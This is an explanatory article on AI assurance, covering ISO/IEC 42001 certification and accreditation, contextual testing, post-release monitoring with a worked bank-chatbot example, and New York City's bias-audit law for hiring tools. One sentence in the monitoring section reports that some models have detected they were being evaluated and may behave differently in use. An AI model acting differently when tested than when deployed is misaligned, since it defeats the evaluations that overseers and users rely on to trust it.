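# AI assurance: third-party certification, testing in context and monitoring after release

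## What AI assurance is and who takes part in it

AI assurance means assessing whether an artificial intelligence system, or the organisation behind it, deserves trust in a stated respect, such as accuracy, security or fair treatment of job applicants, and giving other people evidence for the conclusion. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring (collecting data on how a system behaves), evaluating (judging those data against a standard or rule) and communicating the result, for instance in a report or certificate. The main forms of AI assurance include certification by an independent body, testing in the setting where people will use the system, and monitoring after release.

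People may rely on an untrustworthy AI system or avoid a trustworthy one. Assurance aims for what the British guide calls justified trust, which is trust based on reliable evidence, so an honest assessment will sometimes lead people to trust a system less.

The term "assurance" comes from accountancy, where outside auditors check a company's financial statements. It later spread to cyber security and quality management. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, began work on applying the idea to AI in 2020. CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) compared AI assurance to the checks behind a supermarket ready meal, where the shop and the customer both depend on checks at factories and farms they will never visit. CDEI also complained that people were using "audit" both for reviewing records for compliance and for feeding test inputs into a system to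 look for bias. CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) then proposed a broader distinction between compliance assurance and risk assurance. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard and needs an independent party. Risk assurance is an open-ended examination of what might go wrong, for which good judgement matters more than independence.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, addressed AI assurance in a March 2024 report. One chapter, *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), described a supply of capable evaluators that lagged behind the technology, and supported giving them more training, test data and computing power. It also recorded a continuing dispute over auditors' independence. Some commenters wanted to adopt the independence rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on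 financial auditing. Others warned that an auditor can satisfy any formal rule and still serve the interests of the client who pays.

### Who does the checking

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the vocabulary that certifiers in most industries use. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) sorts checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, the provider examines its own product. In a second-party check, someone with a user's interest in the product examines it, such as a buyer inspecting a supplier. In a third-party check, the examiner is a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

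A consultant who carries out an internal audit under the client's control is still doing first-party work. Regulators and consumer groups count as second parties because they represent users, although most people would call them independent. ISO and IEC also warn against using a contract to decide which label applies. A certifier paid by the company it examines can still be a third party, provided the company does not control it.

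The ISO/IEC test of independence therefore depends on control, not on who pays. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026) takes payment into account by separating three groups: staff of the developer (the organisation that builds an AI model or system) or of the deployer (the one that puts it to use), outside professionals under contract to either, and independent organisations such as universities and civil society groups. Both classifications are worth keeping because the concern about capture that NTIA recorded applies directly to firms that pass the ISO/IEC test but depend on fees from those they examine.

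Assurance does not always require a third party. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), from CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, bases the choice on the level of risk, what customers and regulators demand, and how much independence is needed. Developers can test earliest and see the most, but an outsider who relies on their results has to trust them.

### The chain behind a certificate

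Conformity assessment means checking something against set requirements, and it covers several activities that people don't distinguish in everyday speech. Testing determines one or more characteristics by a fixed procedure; ISO's *Conformity assessment*, a guide for lay readers, gives the example of a blood test. In an inspection, someone examines the thing itself and judges whether it conforms, as with the regular check on a fire extinguisher. In an audit, the auditor systematically gathers evidence about a product, a process or a management system and compares that evidence with requirements fixed beforehand.

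Certification is a written statement by an independent body that requirements are met, made after someone has examined the object and reviewed the results. When a company makes the same statement about its own product, ISO and IEC call it a declaration. Every certificate has a scope, which is the range of objects or characteristics it covers, and it is not in itself a legal guarantee. Since products and companies change, certifiers repeat some of their checks at intervals, which the trade calls surveillance. If a certifier finds that the requirements are no longer met, it can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

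Certifiers and test laboratories can themselves be assessed, through accreditation. An accreditation body examines them and attests that they are competent, impartial and consistent at a particular kind of work. Britain's national accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

These roles form a chain. A standards organisation writes the requirements (ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone). An assurer checks a product or company against them, and the accreditation body checks the assurer. The person who relies on the result, perhaps a purchasing manager or a patient, usually sees only the certificate. Agreements between countries extend the chain across borders. According to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a single organisation of that name replaced two older bodies on 1 January 2026 as the international authority on accreditation.

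The chain can fail at any link, but the standard matters most for AI. If its requirements are vague, even a competent and honest certifier can give the same certificate to a good system and a bad one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". In 2021, CDEI doubted whether the standards then in preparation would be unambiguous and measurable enough to assess compliance against.

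### What assurers depend on

Assurers don't work alone, and writers on the subject speak of an assurance ecosystem. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups. Its paper *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* lists three core components, connected by flows of information: norms and standards, methods and metrics, and providers of assurance. The paper's recommendations, and later papers, add three more, for six in total: access to information for outsiders, demand for their services, and evidence from systems already in use.

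Assurance methods cost money. Dias gives figures for one large exercise, Stanford University's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, which tested 30 models in 42 scenarios. Access to the closed models cost $38,001, and running the open ones took an estimated 19,500 hours of processor time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* put the number of assurance firms in Britain at about 161 in late 2024. Offering assurance does not show that a firm is competent at it, and Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* calls for professional standards, public registers and disciplinary procedures like those of older professions.

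Access and demand are the weaker parts of AI assurance. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* reports that outside assurers often cannot get access to the systems, components and documents they need for a meaningful evaluation. Buyers also seldom ask for their services. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* describes a March 2026 workshop in Glasgow where 52% of attendees named low demand among the biggest gaps. When asked for promising remedies, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose transparency measures such as incident reporting. The attendees were assurance specialists, who stand to gain from more demand for assurance, so the figures are better evidence of opinion in the field than of what the public needs.

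Assurers also told Pratt that monitoring after release is the service clients request least. This leaves the sixth part, feedback, short of evidence from systems in use. Without that evidence, the people who write standards and design tests have little way to learn which of their requirements predicted how systems would perform.

### A model, an application, an organisation, a person

AI assurance can apply to four things that people easily confuse: models, applications, organisations and people. A model is the trained artefact that turns inputs into outputs. An application, or system, is the product around it, with an interface, instructions, sources of data and filters. In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology illustrated the difference with GPT-4, a model, and ChatGPT, the system through which the public used it. For organisations, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how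 they manage their AI work. A person can also hold a certificate, for instance as a trained auditor. NTIA mentions a scheme by the charity ForHumanity that trains auditors to look for risks AI systems pose to people with disabilities.

A certificate for a model, an application, an organisation or an auditor is weak evidence about the others because the examiner looked at different things. For example, two applications may use the same model, but one retrieves current documents and declines questions outside its subject, while the other answers everything from what the model learned in training. No test of the model alone can distinguish them. An auditor who certifies an organisation looks mainly at responsibilities, procedures and records, but a company with excellent procedures can still ship a poor product or knowingly accept a risk that one of its customers would have refused. An auditor's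 own qualification is evidence of what she knows, but it does not show whether the client gave her access to the right files.

One response is to assess more than one object at a time. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University, observe that few existing resources address both the process of building and deploying a system and the outcomes it produces, and they offer a third-party framework that covers both. If an assurer can assess only one object, Partnership on AI holds that assurance is most critical at the system level. That seems right, since the system is what people encounter.

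### Benchmarks, tests in context and monitoring

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which an evaluator runs on a model outside any particular use. Benchmarks are very useful for comparing models because every model gets the same questions and the same marking. They are also fairly cheap. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends them particularly where time, expertise or money is short, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective.

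The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), separates two questions about how far a user can rely on a test score. Construct validity is whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure. External validity is whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones. A set of graduate science questions might measure scientific knowledge very well but be of almost no use to someone choosing a customer service tool. Scores can also mislead through contamination, when a model was trained on the test items, or through saturation, when all the leading models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

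Testing in context starts from the other end, with the use. The evaluator takes the whole application and tries it with the data, users and rules of the place where it will work. How much error is tolerable depends on the place as well. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* notes that a medical transcription system must make fewer mistakes than one that takes meeting notes, and that a tool with good scores on studio recordings will meet accents, background noise and interrupted sentences at work. (Resaro sells this kind of testing, but the point does not depend on who makes it.)

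Dias describes a case from India that shows what context adds to testing. A widely used bias benchmark for question answering covers age, gender, race, religion and several other categories but omits caste, a common basis for discrimination in India. To adapt the benchmark, local evaluators went through the question templates by hand, had annotators check them for relevance, translated them into seven languages and devised new metrics, all before the first experiment. Contextual tests like this are slow and expensive, and their results are hard to compare across settings.

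Benchmarks and contextual tests show only how a certain version of a system handled a certain sample of inputs on a certain date. The developer may later update the model, or users may start asking about other things. Such changes, called drift, make the earlier results less reliable. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, gives further reasons why tests before release fall short. AI systems can give different answers to the same input, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use.

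Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence about a system while it is in use, and acting on that evidence. Rao and colleagues sort it into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays up and consistent. Human factors monitoring covers quality and transparency for users. The other three categories cover security, compliance with rules, and large-scale impacts on people. Monitoring cannot replace a test before release, because it detects a fault only once real users are exposed to it. It also misses errors that nobody notices, such as plausible wrong answers that users have no reason to complain about.

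### A bank's chatbot

A hypothetical bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about accounts, cards and mortgages. It buys one from a supplier that built it on another company's language model.

The supplier holds a certificate stating that it manages its AI work as a published standard requires. The bank's purchasing manager should check that the certifier is accredited for that standard, that the certificate is still valid, and that its scope includes the part of the company that makes the chatbot. If all three are true, she has grounds to expect that the supplier keeps a record of known risks and follows a procedure when it changes the product. She can't tell from the certificate whether the chatbot quotes the right overdraft fee. She can help the testers by passing on the documents behind the certificate, especially the list of known risks and the description of intended use.

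Testing in context has a narrower purpose, which is to check whether, for example, a bank's chatbot answers well enough with that bank's documents and customers. In 2026, weeks before a state election, Resaro tested a chatbot that the interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg planned to use to answer citizens' questions about crime statistics. The testers chose twelve quality indicators, including factual accuracy, tolerance of odd spelling and resistance to manipulation, and graded each from A to E. The minister used the grades to decide on the launch, and ministry staff traced weak results to individual questions. Resaro reports that the chatbot has since performed as expected, but it gives no figures to support this and is describing its own work.

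Suppose the bank's testers take 500 questions from old call-centre records, 450 about accounts and cards and 50 about mortgages, and have experienced staff mark the chatbot's answers. The chatbot gets 9 of the 450 wrong (2%) and 6 of the 50 (12%). Its overall error rate is 15 in 500, or 3%, which is below the bank's limit of 4%. But with a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 5%, so it may exceed the limit. The testers would also want to know where the errors arise, since a wrong fee may come from the model or from an old price list in the documents it uses. They give the people who will run the chatbot the 3% baseline, the warning about mortgages, and the questions to reuse after any update.

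Monitoring checks whether the chatbot is still good enough. Three months after launch, interest rates move, and mortgage questions rise from 10% to 40% of the traffic. The model and its error rate on each kind of question haven't changed, but the overall error rate is now 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%, twice the baseline and well over the limit. The test was sound, but it reflected an earlier mix of customers' questions. The bank will discover the problem only if someone tracks what customers ask and regularly checks a sample of live answers, because complaints alone would catch few of the errors.

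Once the bank knows about the problem, it can send mortgage questions to human staff while the supplier looks for the fault. The testers then use this evidence to draw up a new set of questions with far more about mortgages, and the certifier can ask to see what was done about the bank's fault report on its next surveillance visit to the supplier.

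## Certifying how an organisation manages AI under ISO/IEC 42001

Conventional certifiers are paid to audit organisations against published standards. BSI, a British certifier, audits how companies manage quality, environmental effects, medical devices and IT services, and its accreditation schedule from UKAS (2026) now also lists AI. The method barely changes from one subject to another. Auditors read the rules a company has made for itself, visit to see whether staff follow them, and come back every year.

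ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023, extended this kind of audit to AI. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system". The American National Standards Institute's guide *ISO/IEC 42001* defines this as an organisation's policies and objectives for developing, providing or using AI responsibly, together with its processes for achieving them. Organisations of any size can adopt the standard, including those that only use AI.

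### What the standard requires

The organisation first sets the scope of the management system, which is the part of its AI work that the system covers. The hypothetical supplier of the bank's chatbot might include the chatbot and leave out the software it uses to sort job applications. Within the scope, the organisation must identify and reduce risks over the whole life of each AI system. It also carries out an impact assessment, which covers consequences for individuals, groups and society. In its assessment, the supplier would have to consider what happens to a customer who acts on a wrong answer about her mortgage.

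The organisation then chooses controls, the measures it will take against those risks. Annex A of the standard lists controls to choose from. The organisation doesn't have to adopt them all, but as CertBetter's *How to Get ISO 42001 Certification in United Kingdom* explains, it must write a statement of applicability that says which ones apply and why it has left out the others. It must also audit itself regularly, report the results to its managers and keep improving the system.

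ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate and names no test that a model must pass. Each company decides how well its AI should perform. The think tank CEPA sums up a company's duties under the standard as assigning responsibility, assessing risks, documenting decisions, monitoring performance and responding when problems emerge.

### From application to certificate

Certifiers work under two further standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the rules for auditing management systems of any kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, according to ISO (2025), adds requirements for those who audit AI management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's national accreditation body, reproduces most clauses of both.

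In its application, the company states which activities and sites it wants certified, which processes it has outsourced, and whether a consultant helped build its management system. The certifier can decline the application but must give reasons. If it accepts, it works out what expertise the audit team needs and how long the audit must take. ISO/IEC 42006 includes a method for calculating the audit time, which the certifier may divide among its auditors but may not reduce.

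Before the audit starts, the client must also tell the certifier whether any relevant material, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to show. The certifier then judges whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, the audit does not go ahead until the client agrees to some form of access.

Stage 1 is mainly a document review. The auditors study the design of the management system, including the AI policy and risk assessment, and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. They point out anything that could count against the company later, and it gets time to fix those problems.

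In stage 2 the auditors check whether the system works in practice and whether the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They interview staff, watch them work and go through records. They can do some of this remotely if the certifier has first analysed the risks of doing so. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework* puts the usual length of stage 2 at one to three weeks. Auditors examine only a sample of the evidence and must tell the client so at the closing meeting.

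A failure to meet a requirement is called a nonconformity. Suppose the chatbot supplier's own procedure requires a new impact assessment before every major update. The auditor picks six updates from the past year and finds that one has no assessment. She records the requirement, the update and the missing document. Under the rules, she may not suggest the cause or the remedy, because she would then be acting as a consultant, so the supplier has to find the cause itself.

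A single lapse would probably be a minor nonconformity, and the certifier can issue the certificate once it has accepted the supplier's plan to correct the lapse. If all six assessments were missing, that would probably be a major nonconformity, a fault that undermines what the management system is supposed to achieve. The certifier would then have to verify the correction before issuing the certificate. If it could not do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it would have to repeat stage 2. The people who decide whether to certify the supplier must not have taken part in the audit.

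### Surveillance and renewal

A certificate normally lasts three years. The first surveillance audit must follow within 12 months of the certification decision, and the second comes in the following year. These audits are shorter than the original audit. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, they concentrate on the clauses about operation, performance evaluation and improvement, and on a sample of the Annex A controls. Auditors also review complaints, earlier nonconformities and how the organisation advertises its certificate. In the third year, the certifier audits the whole management system again before the certificate expires.

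Between scheduled audits, the certifier can visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if the company refuses a scheduled audit or if the company's management system persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements. Suspensions seldom last more than six months. If the company has not solved the problem by the certifier's deadline, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

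Yearly visits are infrequent for a technology that changes as fast as AI. NABCB's examples of changes that a certified company must report without delay include new owners, new sites and major changes to the management system, but not a new version of a model. The supplier could therefore replace the language model behind its chatbot a week after a surveillance audit, and the certifier might not look at the change for nearly a year.

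### Rules for the certifier

Most of the impartiality rules are meant to stop certifiers from checking their own work. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment". If it has done internal audits for a company, the recognised safeguard is to wait two years before certifying that company. It may not suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper with a particular consultant. The client still pays the certifier, so the certifier has to examine its own sources of income and show that financial pressure does not affect its judgement.

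ISO/IEC 42006 also sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each needs education or training equivalent to university level, four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training in this type of audit. One year is not much for someone who may have to judge whether a developer has understood the risks of a large language model. However, the team as a whole must cover the technologies in scope, and it can bring in technical experts. Until the end of 2027, team leaders can substitute experience of three information security audits for three AI management audits, presumably because few people have done the latter.

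### Accreditation by UKAS and ANAB

National accreditation bodies check whether certifiers follow these rules, starting with their documents. On the NABCB form, for example, the certifier writes next to each clause where its own procedures deal with it, and the assessors mark the clause yes or no. Assessors also watch the certifier's auditors at work with a real client, which is called a witnessed assessment. In September 2025, UKAS was conducting these assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India. It had seven certifiers close to accreditation and 12 more in a second group. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* reports that the pilot programme has since ended and that applications remain open.

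In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a subsidiary of the American National Standards Institute, accredits certifiers. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the same AI standards as UKAS, plus a rule of its own. ANAB also publishes the names of applicants and promises to respond to any comments received in the first 30 days. Accreditation can be slow. ControlCase, a certifier in Virginia, has a listed application date of 31 March 2025, and its accreditation took effect on 13 August 2026, more than 16 months later.

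At least 11 certifiers held accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 by late 2026, according to certifiers' announcements and trade reports. ANAB accredited Schellman first, in 2024, and has since accredited Sensiba, Perry Johnson Registrars, DEKRA (2025), DQS (2026), BSI (2026), Aprio (2026) and ControlCase. UKAS also accredited BSI, its first, as BSI (2025) announced on 17 November 2025. It later accredited LRQA and, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), ISOQAR. The eleventh is Bureau Veritas, whose *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) names the Italian body Accredia as its accreditor. The full number is probably higher, since other national bodies accredit certifiers too and not every certifier issues a press release. In November 2026, ANAB's list of applicants for ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation still included ControlCase, along with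 five others.

ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, 18 months before the publication of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets AI-specific rules on auditors' experience and audit time. Certifiers therefore issued the earliest accredited certificates under the general rules alone.

### What a certificate states

Amazon Web Services (AWS) was among the first large AI companies to obtain a certificate, in November 2024. AWS says it covers Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. AWS's first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. The accountancy firm KPMG Australia became BSI's first certified client in late 2024. More recent holders include Accelleo, a British defence company (BSI, *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification*, 2026). By mid-2026, CEPA also listed Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders.

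The certificate is a short document that names the company, its location and the certifier. It gives an identification code, its effective and expiry dates, the standard, and a description of the activities, products and services in scope. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires it to identify the version of the statement of applicability on which it is based, and to include a statement that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services as certified.

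When a certificate's scope lists products by name, it is easy to overlook that the certificate does not measure how well those products work. Suprema makes fingerprint and face readers that control entry to buildings. Lagonsin (2026), in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, reports that its certificate covers the AI in its BioStation and BioEntry devices and its BioStar platform. A hospital buying a BioStation reader can conclude that an auditor examined how Suprema manages the AI inside it. The certificate does not show how often the reader admits a stranger or turns away a nurse, or whether it makes more mistakes with some faces than with others.

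An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish that a company obeys the law. ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a management system audit is not an audit of legal compliance, and companies that want a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act will need to follow separate European standards. The audit report stays confidential unless the certified company agrees to release it, so a buyer who wants more than the certificate should ask the company for its statement of applicability, which shows which controls it left out and why.

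An audit of a management system cannot establish that an AI system is safe, but certifiers sometimes imply that it can. DEKRA, for example, advertises certification as "helping customers demonstrate safe, secure, and trustworthy AI from design through deployment". The rules that govern the audit also require a certifier's advertising to be accurate.

### Process and outcomes

Critics object that the certifier examines a process rather than the outcomes the buyer cares about. CEPA, which is fairly sympathetic to the standard, acknowledges that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. The chatbot supplier could learn that its product gets 12% of mortgage questions wrong, enter the problem in its risk register, assign someone to manage it, accept the risk, and keep its certificate.

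On the other side, Cem Onus, a vice president at DEKRA, argues that organisations need proven governance to scale AI responsibly. Certifying process is also practical because an auditor can check it repeatably. The bank's error rate doubled within three months although the model had not changed. By contrast, different auditors will get the same answer when they check whether the supplier carried out an impact assessment before its last update. They can also ask a hospital or a car maker the same question and compare the answers.

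The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to consider some outcomes. They must determine whether the management system is effective and whether the supplier has achieved the objectives it set for that system. But what they examine depends on the objectives the supplier chose. An auditor has to look for evidence about wrong answers if the objective is to keep them below 4%, but looks at attendance records if the objective is for all staff to complete a training course. Suppliers with either objective can end up with the same certificate, and the buyer can't tell them apart without seeing the objectives.

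Repeatability is also limited, because two auditors will agree on whether a risk assessment exists but may well disagree on whether it is any good. To find out how often they disagree, two teams would have to audit the same company independently, which the rules do not require. AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, combines certification with repeated technical tests, so certification can in principle include repeated testing of outcomes.

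### A prototype that grades both

The Carnegie Mellon framework from Kim and colleagues is a prototype with four parts. A responsibility matrix shows how far leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities should be involved at each stage of an AI system's life. The stages run from deciding what problem the system should solve to monitoring it in use. An interview protocol gives the assessor questions for each group. The assessor also collects data, source code, models and documentation.

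The third part is a maturity matrix, which divides each stage into topics. The assessor grades each topic separately for process and outcome, so a team that prepared well can still get a low grade for the result. The grades are lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. One topic is whether the system suits the organisation. For process, the assessor checks whether the team studied how people do the task today and got agreement on any changes to their work. For outcome, the assessor checks whether the system fits the business, and the lowest grade means that the old way of working was better.

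The fourth part is a template for the final report, which gives the whole system one of four ratings. The lowest means that the assessor did not have enough access to carry out the evaluation. The others range from failing to meet baseline expectations to following best practice. Under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, a company that refuses to show essential material gets no audit, and an outsider can't distinguish it from a company that never applied.

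The researchers tried the prototype on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already decommissioned. They interviewed four of the firm's employees. The second helped a public agency to allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. They interviewed seven people there, including three end-users. They used the first case partly to build the matrix and improve the questions, so only the second was a trial of something like the finished product. They also gave each of six experts in assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation of the prototype and asked for their opinions.

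The interviews revealed problems that paperwork might have concealed. The firm had built the tagging tool largely because its leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, with little evidence that it was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted its intended users, and a designer said the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for". An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could easily have missed this, since a company can document and control the risks of a tool that nobody needs. At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected the people it was meant to help, but had no way to find out. Both projects had also lost staff, and with them the knowledge of why earlier teams had made their choices. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation that can afford only one assessment should do it early.

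The experts mostly thought the prototype comprehensive and easy to learn, but they had reservations about using it in practice. Some expected assessors to differ in skill and judgement, which would make the grades hard to repeat. One found the questions too general, and another thought them less suitable for general-purpose AI. A third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. There were only six experts, and they were probably friendly, since the researchers reached them through their own contacts. PwC, which sells assurance services, helped fund the work.

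The pilots are an uneven test of whether to audit process or outcomes. The researchers did not collect either system's data, performance results or documentation, so they learned about outcomes only from what people told them. Critics of auditing process can cite the tagging tool, whose main fault lay outside the usual questions about risk and responsibility. But there is still a practical case for auditing process, because even a team that set out to assess outcomes did not get the evidence it needed. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the poor access that outside assessors generally have, especially where no law entitles them to more.

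## New York City's compulsory bias audits for hiring tools

Assurers who complain that too few companies want their services often ask for legislation. New York City has tried this for hiring software with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), the first law of its kind. Since July 2023, employers in the city may not use certain automated tools to screen applicants unless an outside auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor measures how often the tool favours applicants of each sex and race, whereas an auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 looks mainly at procedures.

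### Which tools and employers the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output about a candidate, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defines that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An output meets the definition only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way. An early draft also covered outputs that modified such a conclusion, but the department dropped those words.

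Whether an employer needs an audit can therefore depend on how it weights its criteria. Suppose a company ranks applicants by a software score for their CV, a written test and an interview. It needs an audit if the software score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if the score counts for 30% and the others for 35% each. In both cases the same software scores the same CVs, and a low score can keep someone from getting the job.

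The law covers jobs done at an office in the city at least part of the time, and remote jobs attached to a city office. It also covers employment agencies in the city. It applies to screening at any stage, so an employer needs an audit even for software that only decides who gets an interview. It doesn't apply to searching a database for people to invite, because those people have not applied. The employer must make sure the audit took place, even if it bought the tool from a vendor.

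### The auditor and the impact ratio

Under the rules, an independent auditor must have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool. During the audit, the auditor also may not work for the vendor or for an employer that wants to use the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. A fee for the audit evidently doesn't count as such an interest, since the city's guidance lets vendors arrange audits of their own tools. The ISO/IEC definition of a third party also allows the client to pay.

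The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, so employers have to judge for themselves whether an auditor is any good. A public comment recorded in the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* asked for auditors to be regulated too.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each group:

**impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group**

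If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The ratio for men is 1, as it always is for the group with the highest selection rate. For tools that score applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants instead of the selection rate.

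The auditor makes these calculations for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, such as Black women. The combinations can reveal gaps that don't show up in the simpler categories. In a hypothetical example in the department's rules, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, a ratio of 0.98. But it selects Native American women at only 0.79 times the rate of white men, the group with the highest selection rate.

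That 0.79 is based on 17 applicants, and the tool selected seven of them. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they justify the omission and still report the group's size and selection rate. This avoids giving weight to chance results in small groups, but it also means that the audit protects the smallest groups least.

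Auditors may not guess an applicant's sex or race from a name or other data. They exclude applicants who did not state this information and report how many they excluded. The minimum audit also does not cover age or disability, or assess whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would usually get excellent impact ratios, at least with large groups.

### Publication, penalties and the missing pass mark

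Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website, or link to one there. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. The employer must also publish the date it began using the tool.

An employer must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days before using such a tool, that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer may refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires an accommodation.

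The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using a tool without a valid audit is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give notice. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could in principle owe roughly $180,000 to $550,000, which would hurt a small firm but might be negligible for a large one.

The law sets no pass mark, so no penalty depends on the audit's result. American employment lawyers often treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but New York didn't adopt that threshold. The city's guidance confirms that employers don't have to take any particular action in response to an audit's findings. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.4 can keep using it after publishing the figure and sending out the required notices.

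Other laws may still stop an employer from using a discriminatory tool. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer can be liable for a tool's discriminatory effect unless it shows that the tool is related to the job, that the business needs it and that no less discriminatory practice would meet that need. A published impact ratio of 0.4 could therefore help a rejected applicant to sue, so employers with the worst results have the strongest reason to decide that the audit law does not apply to them.

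### How pooling hides a problem

Many employers have too few applicants for a reliable calculation, so the rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they are not hiring for similar jobs. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

Suppose that two employers use the same tool, and that each has 100 applicants from group X and 100 from group Y.

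| | Selected from X | Selected from Y | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.5 (group Y) |
| Employer B | 25 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.5 (group X) |
| Both together | 75 of 200 | 75 of 200 | 1 |

At each employer, one group is half as likely as the other to be selected. In the pooled data, both groups have a selection rate of 37.5%, so both employers can publish an impact ratio of 1.

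Pooling can hide a problem even when two employers don't have exactly opposite patterns, which would be unusual. Suppose employer A shares its data with a much larger company that selects 400 of 1,000 applicants from each group. The pooled rates are then 450 of 1,100 for X and 425 of 1,100 for Y. Their ratio is 0.94, which hides most of the disparity in employer A's own ratio of 0.5.

Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose one employer selects 60% of applicants from each group and another selects 20% from each. If 90 of the 100 X applicants go to the first employer and 90 of the 100 Y applicants go to the second, the pooled rates are 56% for X and 24% for Y. The ratio is 0.43, although neither employer treated the groups differently.

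A sensible remedy would be to publish each employer's own ratio beside the pooled one, with a warning where the numbers are small. The rules set only a minimum, so auditors can already do this but are not required to.

### Evidence on compliance

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of compliance. In the early months of enforcement, 155 students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, both under 5% of the total. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

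The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool. Others may have used one but given it too little weight for the law to apply, or decided on doubtful grounds that it fell outside the law's definition. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit report cannot tell whether the employer needed one. They suggested that employers' discretion might also explain the good ratios, if employers with poor results tended not to publish.

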